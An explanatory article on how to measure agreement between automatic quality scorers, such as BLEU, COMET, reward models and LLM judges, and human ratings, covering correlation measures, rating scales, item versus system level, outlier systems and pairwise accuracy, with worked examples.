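# How to measure whether a learned quality or reward model agrees with human ratings

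## What is compared when a scorer is tested against people

A learned scorer is a trained or prompted model that takes a piece of generated text or speech and returns a number for its quality. Developers use these scores to choose between two versions of a translation system, keep the best of several drafts, or set a training target for a language model. They would otherwise have to pay people to judge the output, and good human evaluation is typically too expensive and slow for researchers (Thompson, Mathur and colleagues, 2024, *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*).

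A scorer can stand in for human raters only as well as its scores match their judgements. Researchers call the test of that match meta-evaluation. They collect a human judgement of each output in a set, run the scorer on the same outputs, and summarize how well the two sets of scores agree. Thompson and colleagues note that machine translation researchers have worked for nearly two decades without settling on a single measure of agreement, and the choice of measure can change which scorer ranks first.

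### The human column

The most common kind of human judgement is an ordinal rating, in which the rater picks one of several ordered categories, such as 1 to 5. Researchers usually call this a Likert scale. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) reports a survey of 147 studies of generated text, 82 of which used such a scale. The categories have an order, but the step from 1 to 2 may not be as large as the step from 4 to 5. Often several people rate the same output and researchers average their ratings, which produces values between the steps. Gao, Hu and colleagues calculate in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (2024) that three raters using a 1-to-5 scale can produce 13 different averages.

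Translation research has tried most of the alternatives. Much of its data comes from WMT, a yearly machine translation conference that runs public contests for translation systems and for the scorers that grade them. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Google, 2025) describes three kinds of WMT rating. In direct assessment, used from 2015 to 2023, mostly non-expert raters scored each translation from 0 to 100, across nearly 50 language pairs. Since 2020, raters have also marked individual errors using Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), for a much smaller set of languages. The MQM score adds 1 point for each minor error and 5 for each major one. In the third method, used since 2024, an expert marks the errors and then sets a 0-to-100 slider for the whole translation. In the 2025 contest, the slider was labelled "broken" at 0, "flawed" at 33, "good" at 66 and "perfect" at 100 (Lavie, Hanneman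 and colleagues, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, 2025).

Other projects drop the scale altogether and collect preference labels, in which a person looks at two outputs and chooses the better one. Rankings yield the same kind of data in bulk. WMT judges used to put five translations of a sentence in order, and each such ranking contains up to ten pairwise choices, as Han (2016), in *Machine Translation Evaluation Resources and Methods*, explains. A preference label carries no amount. It records that one output won, whether narrowly or by a mile, and *Beyond correlation* (2024) accordingly treats such labels as nominal data, meaning categories without any order. (A statistical model such as Bradley-Terry can turn many labels into a score for each competitor.)

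A figure for "agreement with humans" also means little unless the reader knows which humans gave the ratings. SummEval, a public collection of 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles, has ratings from three experts and five crowdworkers. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one language model's scores with both panels' ratings of the same summaries. The correlation was between 0.43 and 0.61 with the experts and between 0.03 and 0.07 with the crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' average ratings were reliable, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation, and the experts' ratings predicted those averages no better than the model's scores did. The two groups seem to have been judging different things.

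### The scorer's column

The oldest scorers still in wide use involve no learning. An overlap score counts the words or characters that an output shares with a reference, which is a text that a person wrote for the same input. Suppose the reference is "The committee approved the new budget on Monday" and the output has "passed" in place of "approved". Seven of the output's eight words occur in the reference, as do five of its seven two-word sequences, three of its six three-word sequences and two of its five four-word sequences. BLEU, which dates from 2002, combines these four shares over a whole test set and lowers the score if the output is too short. ROUGE, designed for summaries, measures how much of the reference appears in the output, while chrF counts runs of characters. Changing "passed" to "rejected" leaves the BLEU score unchanged, although the sentence now reports the opposite.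 As Han says, word overlap is a poor substitute for similarity of meaning. But it is very fast, costs almost nothing, needs no training data and predates learned scorers. It is therefore the natural baseline, since a learned scorer that cannot beat a word count is not worth its expense. Lavie and colleagues still included BLEU, chrF and a BLEU variant called spBLEU among the 48 scorers they compared in 2025.

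Developers build learned metrics such as COMET by fine-tuning a pretrained language model to predict human ratings. They build reward models in much the same way, from human ratings or preferences, but use them to select outputs or to train another model. An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to rate an output or choose between two. The boundaries between these types are loose. For example, *AQAScore* (Kuan, Chang and Lee, 2026) scores computer-generated sound by asking a language model that accepts audio whether a clip contains the events in its description, then taking the probability of "Yes" as the score.

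A scorer's outputs rarely have the same units as the human ratings. A probability lies between 0 and 1, an LLM judge told to rate from 1 to 5 returns whole numbers in that range, and a reward model's output may have no fixed range. Some measures of agreement are unaffected by this difference, but others are useless unless the units match.

### The measures, on five outputs

For example, people might rate five outputs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a seven-point scale, and three scorers then grade the same outputs.

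| Output | People | Scorer A | Scorer B | Scorer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.4 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.0 | 4 | 6 |

Scorer A puts the items in the right order, but its last score is far from the rest. Scorer B's scores are close to the human ratings, but it puts two pairs of neighbouring items in the wrong order. Scorer C's scores are always exactly one point higher than the human ratings.

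In the formulas below, $h_i$ is the human rating of output $i$, $m_i$ is the scorer's number for it, $n$ is the number of outputs, and a bar marks an average.

**Pearson correlation** measures how closely the points fall along a straight line when the two columns are plotted against each other:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)(m_i-\bar m)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)^2 \,\sum_i (m_i-\bar m)^2}}$$

Pearson correlation runs from −1, when the points lie exactly on a falling line, to 1, when they lie exactly on a rising line. A value of 0 means there is no linear trend, though there may be a curved one. Scorer C gets 1 because adding a constant shifts the line without bending it. Scorer B gets 8/10, or 0.8. Scorer A gets only 0.77, even though it puts every item in the correct order.

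Pearson can also be written as a comparison of pairs, which explains what went wrong for scorer A. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (Dilanni and Deutsch, 2025) proves that the correlation of two columns equals the correlation of the differences between all pairs of entries in them, so pairs with big gaps carry more weight than pairs with small ones. For scorer A, the four pairs that include the fifth output contribute 28 of the 30 units in the numerator of this pairwise version, and the other six contribute 2. A single extreme output can also inflate a scorer's correlation. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) adds one point at (100, 100) to a noisy but roughly linear set of made-up scores. Pearson rises to 0.99, against 0.82 for Kendall's measure, which ignores the size of gaps.

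**Spearman correlation** is Pearson applied to ranks. The lowest number in each column becomes 1, the next lowest 2, and so on. If no two entries are equal, the formula shortens to

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of output $i$. Scorer B misplaces four outputs by one rank each, so $\rho = 1 - 24/120 = 0.8$. Scorers A and C both get 1.

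**Kendall correlation** works on pairs directly. Five outputs form ten pairs. A pair is concordant if the scorer puts its two members in the same order as people do and discordant if it reverses them. With $C$ concordant and $D$ discordant pairs and no ties,

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Scorer B reverses two pairs of the ten, so $\tau = (8-2)/10 = 0.6$. **Pairwise accuracy** uses the same counts and is easier to read, being simply the share of pairs in the right order:

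$$\text{acc} = \frac{C}{n(n-1)/2}$$

For B that is 0.8. Without ties the two measures hold the same information. Every pair is then either concordant or discordant, so $C + D$ equals the total number of pairs, which can be written $P$. Substituting $D = P - C$ gives $\tau = (2C-P)/P = 2\,\text{acc} - 1$, and therefore

$$\text{acc} = \frac{\tau+1}{2}$$

A Kendall value of 0 means that the scorer puts half the pairs in the right order, which is what random guessing would achieve on average. This relationship no longer holds when some pairs are tied, and ties are common in real ratings. If raters place 100 outputs on a five-point scale, at least 20 must share a value. Researchers have proposed several ways of counting tied pairs, and the results can differ a great deal.

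Mean absolute error and mean squared error drop order and trend and measure distance:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |m_i-h_i| \qquad\qquad \text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (m_i-h_i)^2$$

**Mean absolute error** is the average size of a miss, in points on the rating scale. **Mean squared error** counts one miss of two points as much as four misses of one point. Some researchers take its square root to return to the units of the scale. **Exact agreement** is the share of outputs for which $m_i = h_i$. It suits whole-number ratings, because even a good judge that returns whole numbers cannot match a human average such as 3.67.

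| Measure | Scorer A | Scorer B | Scorer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.77 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Spearman | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Kendall | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Mean absolute error (lower is better) | 2.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Mean squared error (lower is better) | 5.66 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Exact agreement | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

A and C both score perfectly on the rank measures, ahead of B. C has the highest Pearson correlation and A the lowest. B has the lowest error of both kinds and is the only scorer with any exact agreement. Which scorer is best depends on the job. A or C would pick the best of five drafts correctly, but B would not. B is the best choice for printing a predicted rating next to each output, because its scores are the closest to the human ratings without adjustment.

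The faults also differ in how easily a developer can fix them. Subtracting 1 from each score fixes scorer C. Scorer A needs a table that converts its scores to the seven-point scale, and the developer needs some more human ratings to build one. No conversion can fix scorer B, because it ranks some items in the wrong order. A low rank correlation is therefore a more serious problem than a large constant error.

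Exact agreement can also be misleading. A scorer that gives every output a 3 agrees with people on one output in five, as often as B does, and its mean absolute error of 1.2 can look respectable. Its correlations are undefined because its scores don't vary. Chance-corrected agreement measures are designed to deal with such scorers by subtracting the agreement that guessing would achieve.

Real scorers can also have similar correlations but different errors. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compares two small LLM judges with human ratings. The Pearson correlation is 0.275 for LLaMA-3-8B (95% confidence interval 0.145 to 0.405) and 0.340 for Qwen2.5-7B (0.178 to 0.491). These intervals overlap so much that there may be no real difference. The errors clearly differ, at 27.71 points for LLaMA and 18.64 for Qwen, with intervals far apart. Part of the reason is that LLaMA has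 the same fault as scorer C, but much larger. Its scores are on average 23 points higher than the human ones (the mean of $m_i - h_i$, keeping the signs), a bias that correlation cannot detect.

Different correlations can also rank scorers differently. Kuan and colleagues ran their method with several underlying models on a set of sound clips that people had rated from 1 to 5. The "Think" version of Audio Flamingo 3 had a higher Pearson correlation than Qwen2.5-Omni-7B (0.582 versus 0.518), but Qwen was slightly higher on Spearman (0.589 versus 0.587) and Kendall (0.429 versus 0.419). Kendall values are usually lower than Spearman values for the same data, as they are here, so comparing one scorer's Kendall with another's Spearman is misleading.

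### What an ordinal scale permits

The standard vocabulary for this problem comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, whose *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) sorted scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing information. On an ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, only order matters, so any change that preserves order is allowed. An interval scale also has equal steps, so the only changes allowed are multiplying by a positive constant and adding any constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. On this view, a statistic suits a scale if it keeps its meaning under every change the scale allows.

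Spearman, Kendall and pairwise accuracy are suitable for ordinal ratings because they depend only on order. Pearson is suitable only for interval scales. Mean absolute and squared error require equal steps too, but the scores and ratings must also share a zero and a unit. Exact agreement requires common labels but no order, so it treats a mismatch between 2 and 1 as just as wrong as one between 5 and 1.

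Stevens suggested squaring the numbers on a scale to check whether it is an interval scale. If it still serves its purpose afterwards, it is not. Squaring the five human ratings gives 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25, which are in the same order as before, so every rank measure in the table is unchanged. Pearson moves from 0.77 to 0.86 for scorer A, from 0.80 to 0.78 for B and from 1.00 to 0.98 for C, which puts A ahead of B. If the steps on the rating scale have no fixed size, the original ratings are no more correct than the squared ones, and Pearson can't be used to decide whether A or B is better.

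Stevens also had reservations about Spearman's rank correlation, which he held assumes equal intervals between successive ranks, and he listed it with the interval statistics. The concern has some merit when interpreting the coefficient, since Spearman squares the differences between ranks, so a miss of two places counts four times as much as a miss of one. But the coefficient stays the same under any order-preserving relabelling of the scores, which is the property that matters for comparing scorers. The objection doesn't apply to Kendall's correlation, which never subtracts one rank from another.

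Researchers have long disagreed about how much it matters if the steps on a rating scale are uneven. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, cite a survey in which 31 of 38 papers using Likert scales treated the steps as equal and only one gave a reason. They add that nobody can verify what distances a rater had in mind, and that standardising each person's ratings does not help if the steps are uneven. By contrast, *Crowd-sourcing NLG Data* (2016) reports average Likert ratings and defends the choice by citing several statisticians, two of whom had called the practice "perfectly appropriate". Stevens himself granted means on ordinal data "a kind of pragmatic sanction", because they often lead to fruitful results.

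Using the sizes of differences also has an advantage, because a rank measure penalizes swapping two nearly identical systems as much as swapping the best with the worst. Many systems differ by very little, and *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (2020) reports that WMT moved to Pearson for comparing whole systems in 2014 for this reason. Pearson on ordinal ratings seems usually informative but occasionally wrong, especially when two scorers are close or a few extreme outputs dominate. Deutsch and colleagues recommend reporting both Pearson and Kendall where linearity and order both matter. If the two put the scorers in the same order, uneven steps in the rating scale are less of a worry.

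A 0-to-100 slider offers finer steps than a Likert scale, and Ethayarajh and Jurafsky prefer it, but one rater may give all their scores between 0 and 10 and another between 90 and 100. Averaging their scores then mixes differences in quality with differences in how each rater uses the scale. Error counts have a natural zero and a definite unit, though counting a major error as five minor ones is a convention.

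### Item level, system level and grouping

Real test data form a grid rather than a single list like the five outputs above, because several systems each produce an output for each of many inputs. A correlation over a grid can be computed in more than one way. The smallest useful example has two inputs and three systems. Each cell gives the human rating first and the scorer's number second.

| | System P | System Q | System R |
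|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 (hard) | 1 / 2 | 2 / 1 | 3 / 3 |
| Input 2 (easy) | 5 / 4 | 6 / 6 | 7 / 5 |
| Average | 3 / 3 | 4 / 3.5 | 5 / 4 |

At **system level**, the researcher compares the average human score for each system with the scorer's average. If the human averages for three systems are 3, 4 and 5 and the scorer's are 3, 3.5 and 4, the Pearson correlation is 1. At **item level**, which translation researchers call segment level, the researcher compares scores for single outputs. The result then depends on the **grouping**, which is the choice of which outputs to compare with one another before averaging the results.

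One grouping compares only outputs for the same input. With $N$ systems and $M$ inputs, $h_{ij}$ and $m_{ij}$ for the two scores of system $i$ on input $j$, and $c$ for whichever correlation is in use, the formula is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} c\big((h_{ij})_{i=1}^{N},\,(m_{ij})_{i=1}^{N}\big)$$

In the table, the scorer swaps P and Q on the first input and Q and R on the second. Pearson is 0.5 for each input, so the average is 0.5. A different grouping compares outputs of the same system across inputs, then averages over systems. All three systems do better on the second input in both columns, so this correlation is 1, but with only two inputs it could only have been 1 or −1. Pooling all six outputs without grouping gives a Pearson correlation of 0.90. The same twelve numbers therefore give 1, 0.5, 1 or 0.90, depending on how they are compared. Names for these options vary from paper to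 paper. Gao and colleagues, for example, use "item level" only for the comparison within each system.

The system-level figure is high because the scorer's mistakes cancel out: it overrates P on one input and underrates it on the other. Averaging over hundreds of inputs has the same effect. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) reports that in older translation data, BLEU correlated above 0.9 with human ratings at system level but below 0.5 at item level. Gao and colleagues found the gap across 30 sets of ratings for summaries, stories, dialogue, translations and texts written from data. BLEU averaged 0.52 at system level and −0.01 within systems. GPT-4, judging on a 1-to-5 scale, averaged 0.92 and 0.31, so even a scorer that agrees closely with people about systems can agree much less about single texts.

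System-level figures rest on very few points. Fourteen systems form 91 pairs, so pairwise accuracy can take only 92 values, and Thompson and colleagues found that 21 scorers in one 2022 translation test shared just 11 distinct results. Averaging the ratings for each system also brings back the equal-step assumption, even if the researcher then uses a rank measure on the averages. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky prove that averaging Likert ratings can reverse a true preference. Suppose a rater feels quality as a continuous amount and rounds it up to the next whole number. System X always produces texts worth 2.9, and the rater gives each a 3. Half of system Y's texts are worth 2.1 and half 3.1, which become 3 and 4. Y therefore has the higher average rating, 3.5 to 3, although X's texts are better on average, 2.9 to 2.6. This effect can reverse the order of two systems only if they are within one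 point of each other, but systems under comparison often are that close.

Less visibly, pooling also rewards a scorer for telling hard inputs from easy ones. In the small table, nine of the fifteen possible pairs set an output for the hard input against an output for the easy one, and the scorer gets all nine right. A scorer that ignored the outputs and gave 1 to everything for the first input and 2 to everything for the second would have a pooled Pearson correlation of 0.93, higher than the 0.90 of the scorer in the table. Dilanni and Deutsch show the same problem with real English-to-German translations from 2024. One scorer in their test saw only the source sentence, not the translation. It scores 0 within inputs, as it should, but 0.262 when all outputs are pooled, ahead of BLEU at 0.149.

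Yet pooling does well by other standards. Gao and colleagues compared twelve combinations of grouping method and correlation coefficient. They split the inputs of each data set in half at random and checked whether the scorers ranked similarly on both halves. Pooled Pearson was the most consistent, at 0.774 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings, while system-level Spearman was the least consistent, at 0.485. Pooled Pearson was also the best at telling scorers apart statistically. However, part of what it measures so consistently is how well a scorer predicts the difficulty of the input.

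Whether that part is a flaw depends on the use. A translation agency that wants to find the worst sentences in a long document has to compare outputs for different inputs, so a scorer that recognises hard sentences helps. A program that generates twenty drafts and keeps one compares only drafts for the same input, so the within-input figure is the relevant one. For this second use, Dilanni and Deutsch propose a compromise in which the differences between outputs for the same input are pooled over all inputs and used to compute one Pearson correlation. The source-only scorer's correlation then drops to 0, and BLEU's is 0.151. The calculation still uses the whole data set instead of a dozen or two outputs at a time. It remains sensitive to extreme values, as Pearson correlation is, and Dilanni and Deutsch suggest handling this by inspecting the data and clipping the scores.

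## BLEU and the correlation of system averages with human ratings

Kishore Papineni and three colleagues at IBM introduced BLEU in 2002 and showed that its scores for whole systems closely followed human ratings of those systems. This system-level correlation made BLEU the standard score in machine translation. Later researchers repeated the comparison many times and found anything from near-perfect agreement to none. Much of this variation came from the choice of systems, which affects the test of any scorer.

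### The formula

BLEU combines the shares of an output's one- to four-word sequences, called n-grams, that also occur in a reference. A plain count would reward repetition. If the reference is "The committee approved the new budget on Monday", an output consisting of the word "the" eight times would get full marks for single words. BLEU therefore clips the count, so that an n-gram earns credit only as many times as it occurs in any one reference. The reference contains "the" twice, so the repetitive output gets 2/8. Over a whole test set the clipped precision is

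$$p_n = \frac{\sum_{S}\sum_{g \in S} \text{count}_{\text{clip}}(g)}{\sum_{S}\sum_{g \in S} \text{count}(g)}$$

where $S$ runs over the output sentences and $g$ over the n-grams in each.

Precision alone would favour short outputs that leave out anything doubtful. BLEU handles this with a brevity penalty. If $c$ is the total length of the outputs and $r$ the total length of the references (taking the one closest in length when a sentence has several), then

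$$\text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1-r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases} \qquad\qquad \text{BLEU} = \text{BP}\cdot\exp\Big(\tfrac14\sum_{n=1}^{4} \ln p_n\Big)$$

The exponential is the geometric mean of the four precisions. In the earlier example, where the output has the synonym "passed" in place of "approved", the precisions are 7/8, 5/7, 3/6 and 2/5. Their product is 0.125 and the output is as long as the reference, so BLEU is $0.125^{1/4}$, or 0.59. The fragment "The committee approved the new" would score almost as high, at 0.55, because its four precisions are perfect and only the brevity penalty of $e^{1-8/5}$ lowers its score.

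BLEU's geometric mean is zero if any of its terms is zero, which happens whenever a sentence shares no four-word sequence with a reference. This is one reason BLEU works badly on single sentences. BLEU also adds up the counts for the whole test set before dividing, so a system's score is not the average of its sentence scores. Researchers usually multiply the score by 100, and a "BLEU point" is one unit on that scale.

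### The first validation

Papineni and colleagues tested BLEU on English translations of Chinese news by three commercial translation programs and two human translators, treating all five as systems. Ten native speakers of English and ten native speakers of Chinese who lived in the United States rated the translations from 1 to 5. BLEU's correlation with the average ratings was 0.99 for the English speakers and 0.96 for the Chinese speakers.

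The correlation was based on only five points, which were far apart because two of the "systems" were people and machine translation was still poor. It was good evidence that BLEU could distinguish human translations from machine ones, but weak evidence that it could rank two programs of similar quality, which is the comparison developers make most often. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) later checked BLEU's rankings against human ratings in yearly contests, and developers began to tune their systems to maximize their BLEU scores.

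### Counterexamples

In 2006 Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn argued in *Re-evaluating the Role of Bleu in Machine Translation Research* that a higher BLEU score was neither necessary nor sufficient for a better translation. Their first point was that the formula constrains word order very little. One system in NIST's 2005 contest produced a sentence that starts "Appeared calm when he was taken to the American plane" and ends "which will to Miami, Florida". It has 18 words, counting punctuation marks, and 15 of them earn credit against four references. No reference contains "when" or "taken", and clipping removes credit for one of the two commas. The references match 10 of the sentence's 17 two-word sequences, 5 of its 16 three-word sequences and 3 of its 15 four-word sequences. One reference also has 18 words, so there is no length penalty, and the BLEU score is 0.42.

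The sentence divides into eight pieces, and no two-word sequence that spans a join between them matches a reference translation. Rearranging the pieces therefore cannot lose a match, so all 8! = 40,320 orders score at least as well as the original, including one that begins "which will he was, when taken". Some sentences in the contest had more than $10^{73}$ such orders.

These variants are artificial, but Callison-Burch and colleagues also found real translations with similar counts and very different ratings. According to one reference translation, a man named Kharazi would boycott a conference. One system's translation omitted the boycott. It matched 27 words and 10 four-word sequences in the reference, and judges gave it 2s and 3s on five-point scales. Another system's translation, which included the phrase "will not attend", matched 24 words and 12 four-word sequences, and judges gave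 it 4s and 5s.

The contest also provided a counterexample at the system level. Judges rated seven Arabic-to-English entries, and the one they ranked first came sixth on BLEU. English speakers had produced that entry by choosing among machine translations of each phrase and editing the result. The other six were statistical systems trained on the same texts, and their developers had tuned most of them for BLEU. The squared Pearson correlation ($R^2$) between BLEU and the human ratings of adequacy (how much of the meaning came through) was 0.14 with all seven entries and 0.87 without the edited one. The corresponding values for fluency were 0.002 and 0.742.

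Choosing which point to drop after seeing the plot can make a correlation look better or worse, so Callison-Burch and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a new experiment. They compared Systran, a French-to-English program built from hand-written rules, with two statistical systems. One was trained on about 15 million words in each language and the other on 1/64 of that, an amount they chose so that its BLEU score would be just above Systran's. Three judges then rated 300 sentences from each system, and they rated Systran far higher than its BLEU score suggested. Three systems are too few to show much about correlation in general, but the result points to a specific bias, since statistical systems learn to reproduce common word sequences and BLEU rewards those sequences. Callison-Burch and colleagues concluded that BLEU was suitable for tracking changes to one system or comparing systems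 of similar design, but not for comparing systems that work in very different ways.

### Reiter's review

Reiter (2018), in *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU*, collected the evidence available by mid-2017. Reiter searched the main archive of language technology papers with a fixed list of terms and kept studies that correlated standard BLEU with human evaluations of at least five systems or five texts. That left 34 papers with 284 correlations. Reiter judged them by a standard from medicine, where researchers ask whether a quick measurement, such as the amount of virus in the blood, can stand in for the outcome that matters to patients. This standard counts a correlation of 0.85 or more as high, 0.70 to 0.85 as medium and anything lower as low.

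Most of the system-level correlations for machine translation were medium or high. Correlations for single translated texts were poor, and for other kinds of generated text they were poor at both levels. Reiter therefore found support only for the use that Papineni and colleagues had first proposed for BLEU, which was to help developers discard bad ideas quickly while building a translation system. The evidence did not support using BLEU to score individual texts, to evaluate text generation outside translation, or to provide the main proof in a scientific paper that one method is better than another.

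The correlation was unstable even in the favourable group. WMT tested BLEU on English-to-German news translation every year from 2007 to 2016, and the correlation was −0.43 in 2009, 0.83 in 2013, 0.22 in 2014 and 0.78 in 2016. WMT's switch from Spearman to Pearson correlation in 2014 may explain some of the changes from then on, but not the earlier rise. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) offers what may be a better explanation for the low values up to 2012. Strong rule-based systems still competed in those years and tended to get low BLEU scores, as Systran had.

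Reiter also questioned the human evaluations. Only one of the 34 papers correlated system-level BLEU with how well people performed a task using the text, and all of its correlations were low or negative. The rest relied on ratings or rankings, mostly by paid workers or the researchers themselves. A high correlation in this literature therefore means that BLEU agrees with people's opinions of a text under test conditions, and does not measure how useful the text is to a real reader.

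### Outlier systems

By 2019 most WMT entries were neural networks, and metrics that use a reference translation generally had system-level correlations with human ratings above 0.8. Mathur and colleagues reanalysed that year's data and found that some of the highest correlations were due to a few very poor systems.

A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose ten systems have human ratings and scores that are completely unrelated, so that Pearson's correlation is 0. An eleventh system then joins them, $d$ standard deviations below the average of the ten in both columns. The correlation for all eleven is

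$$r = \frac{d^2}{d^2 + 11}$$

which is 0.69 when $d$ is 5 and 0.90 when $d$ is 10. The scorer still cannot rank the ten original systems. Kendall's correlation moves much less, because only 10 of the 55 pairs include the newcomer. If it was 0 before, it becomes 10/55, or 0.18, however bad the eleventh system is. The extreme point that Deutsch and colleagues added to their made-up scores shows the same difference in sensitivity.

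The usual way to find outliers is to count how many standard deviations each value lies from the mean, but the outlier shifts the mean and inflates the standard deviation. Mathur and colleagues used medians instead. For human system scores $s_i$, they calculated the median absolute deviation and a robust score for each system:

$$\text{MAD} = 1.483 \times \text{median}_i\,\big|s_i - \text{median}(s)\big| \qquad\qquad z_i = \frac{s_i - \text{median}(s)}{\text{MAD}}$$

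They removed every system whose $z$ was above 2.5 or below −2.5. The factor 1.483 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve. For example, suppose five systems have average ratings of 40, 70, 72, 74 and 76. The median is 72, the distances from it are 32, 2, 0, 2 and 4, and the median distance is 2. The MAD is therefore 1.483 × 2 = 2.97, and the worst system gets a $z$ of −10.8 and is removed. If $z$ were computed from the mean and standard deviation instead, the same system would be only 2 standard deviations below average and would stay in.

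The procedure uses only the human ratings. A system can also stand out because a scorer gave it a very inaccurate score, and removing that system would hide the scorer's error.

The table gives Pearson's correlation before and after removal for five of the language pairs. ESIM is a learned metric. YiSi-2 compares the translation with the source text and uses no reference.

| Language pair | Systems | BLEU | chrF | ESIM | YiSi-2 |
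|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 22 → 20 | 0.97 → 0.81 | 0.98 → 0.88 | 0.99 → 0.93 | 0.92 → −0.01 |
| English–Kazakh | 11 → 9 | 0.85 → 0.58 | 0.97 → 0.90 | 0.98 → 0.90 | 0.34 → 0.69 |
| German–Czech | 11 → 10 | 0.87 → 0.74 | 0.97 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.99 | 0.61 → 0.12 |
| Chinese–English | 15 → 13 | 0.90 → 0.81 | 0.96 → 0.84 | 0.99 → 0.96 | 0.94 → 0.62 |
| Gujarati–English | 11 → 10 | 0.83 → 0.97 | 0.95 → 0.96 | 0.88 → 0.99 | −0.57 → 0.82 |

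For English to German, BLEU's correlation with human ratings was almost as high as ESIM's until the two outlier systems were removed. YiSi-2's correlation of 0.92 came entirely from those two systems. When Mathur and colleagues drew random samples of ten systems from the 22, every scorer they plotted had a correlation above 0.97 whenever the sample included the worst system.

In the Gujarati row, by contrast, removing the weakest system raised most of the scorers' correlations, because they had scored it too highly. The trimmed figure hides this fault, so Mathur and colleagues advise against reporting that figure alone. They also recommend plotting the scores, since very different patterns of error can produce the same coefficient.

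### Systems of similar quality

Removing outliers also narrows the range of quality in the data, and this lowers a correlation even if the scorer is no worse than before. The effect is called range restriction. Suppose a scorer's number for each system is the system's true quality plus a random error. If quality has standard deviation $\sigma_q$ across the systems and the error has standard deviation $\sigma_e$, the expected correlation is roughly

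$$r = \frac{\sigma_q}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}}$$

For the same size of error, $r$ is 0.95 if the systems' quality varies three times as much as the error, and 0.45 if it varies half as much. Some of the falls in the table may therefore reflect the narrower range of quality rather than a fault that the outliers had hidden. Comparing the scorers is more informative than looking at the size of each fall, because all of them were tested on the same narrower range, and BLEU's correlation usually fell more than ESIM's.

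The organizers of the 2019 WMT metrics contest calculated correlations for only the best systems in each language pair, reducing the number step by step to four. In 7 of 18 language pairs, the correlation fell towards zero or below it. The tiny samples and the closeness of the systems being compared are likelier causes than a failure of scorers on good translations. Mathur and colleagues tested this by moving a window of fixed size from the worst systems to the best. With four German-to-English systems at a time, BLEU's correlation was 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 for the top four, and the values fluctuated in the same way at other levels of quality.

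*Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range* (2020) reports a similar pattern for summaries. It compares automatic scores with one another, without human ratings, and finds that they agree over the full range of summaries but disagree within the low, middle and high parts. Agreement depended on the width of the range, and its position had little effect. *Beyond correlation* describes the problem for PESQ and VISQOL, which score speech quality. When the recordings were split into halves or quarters by human rating, both the Pearson and Spearman correlations differed significantly from their values for the whole set.

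A correlation is therefore most useful when the test systems differ in quality about as much as the systems the scorer will have to compare. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) kept only pairs of summarization systems with the small score differences common in practice. Their best estimate of the correlation between ROUGE and human judgement was then close to 0.

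### Accuracy on pairs of systems

Most researchers use BLEU to claim that one system beats another. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) examined 769 papers from 2010 to 2020 and found that a growing number relied on differences in BLEU alone, without a significance test or human evaluation. Over the same period, researchers proposed at least 108 metrics as improvements on BLEU. Papers commonly reported gains of one or two BLEU points, but Mathur and colleagues found that differences of this size matched a real improvement in human ratings only about half the time. Even when two systems were three to five points apart, their human ratings did not differ significantly in about a quarter of cases.

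Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues at Microsoft tested scorers directly on this kind of decision in *To Ship or Not to Ship* (2021). They used the company's human evaluations from mid-2018 to early 2021, which contained 2.3 million ratings of 4,380 systems in 232 translation directions. By comparison, a year of WMT data covered about 170 systems. In each evaluation, paid bilingual raters scored translations from two to four systems on a scale of 0 to 100. They saw the source sentence but no reference, so they could not favour translations that resembled one. All the systems in an evaluation translated the same sentences, usually about 500, and each rater scored the same number of translations from each system.

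This gave 3,344 pairs of systems, with both systems in each pair taken from the same evaluation, and the researchers calculated each scorer's pairwise accuracy over them. Pearson and Spearman correlations were unsuitable for score differences pooled across languages because some scorers' scores varied more widely for some languages than for others. Pairwise accuracy is unaffected by this variation because it depends only on which system in each pair comes out ahead.

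| Scorer | Trained on human ratings | All 3,344 pairs | 1,717 pairs with a significant human difference | 541 of those, without the clearest differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | yes | 83.4% | 96.5% | 90.6% |
| Prism | no | 80.6% | 94.5% | 86.3% |
| BLEURT | yes | 80.0% | 93.8% | 84.1% |
| ESIM | yes | 78.7% | 92.9% | 82.8% |
| BERTScore | no | 78.3% | 92.2% | 81.0% |
| chrF | no | 75.6% | 89.5% | 75.0% |
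| BLEU | no | 74.6% | 88.2% | 74.3% |

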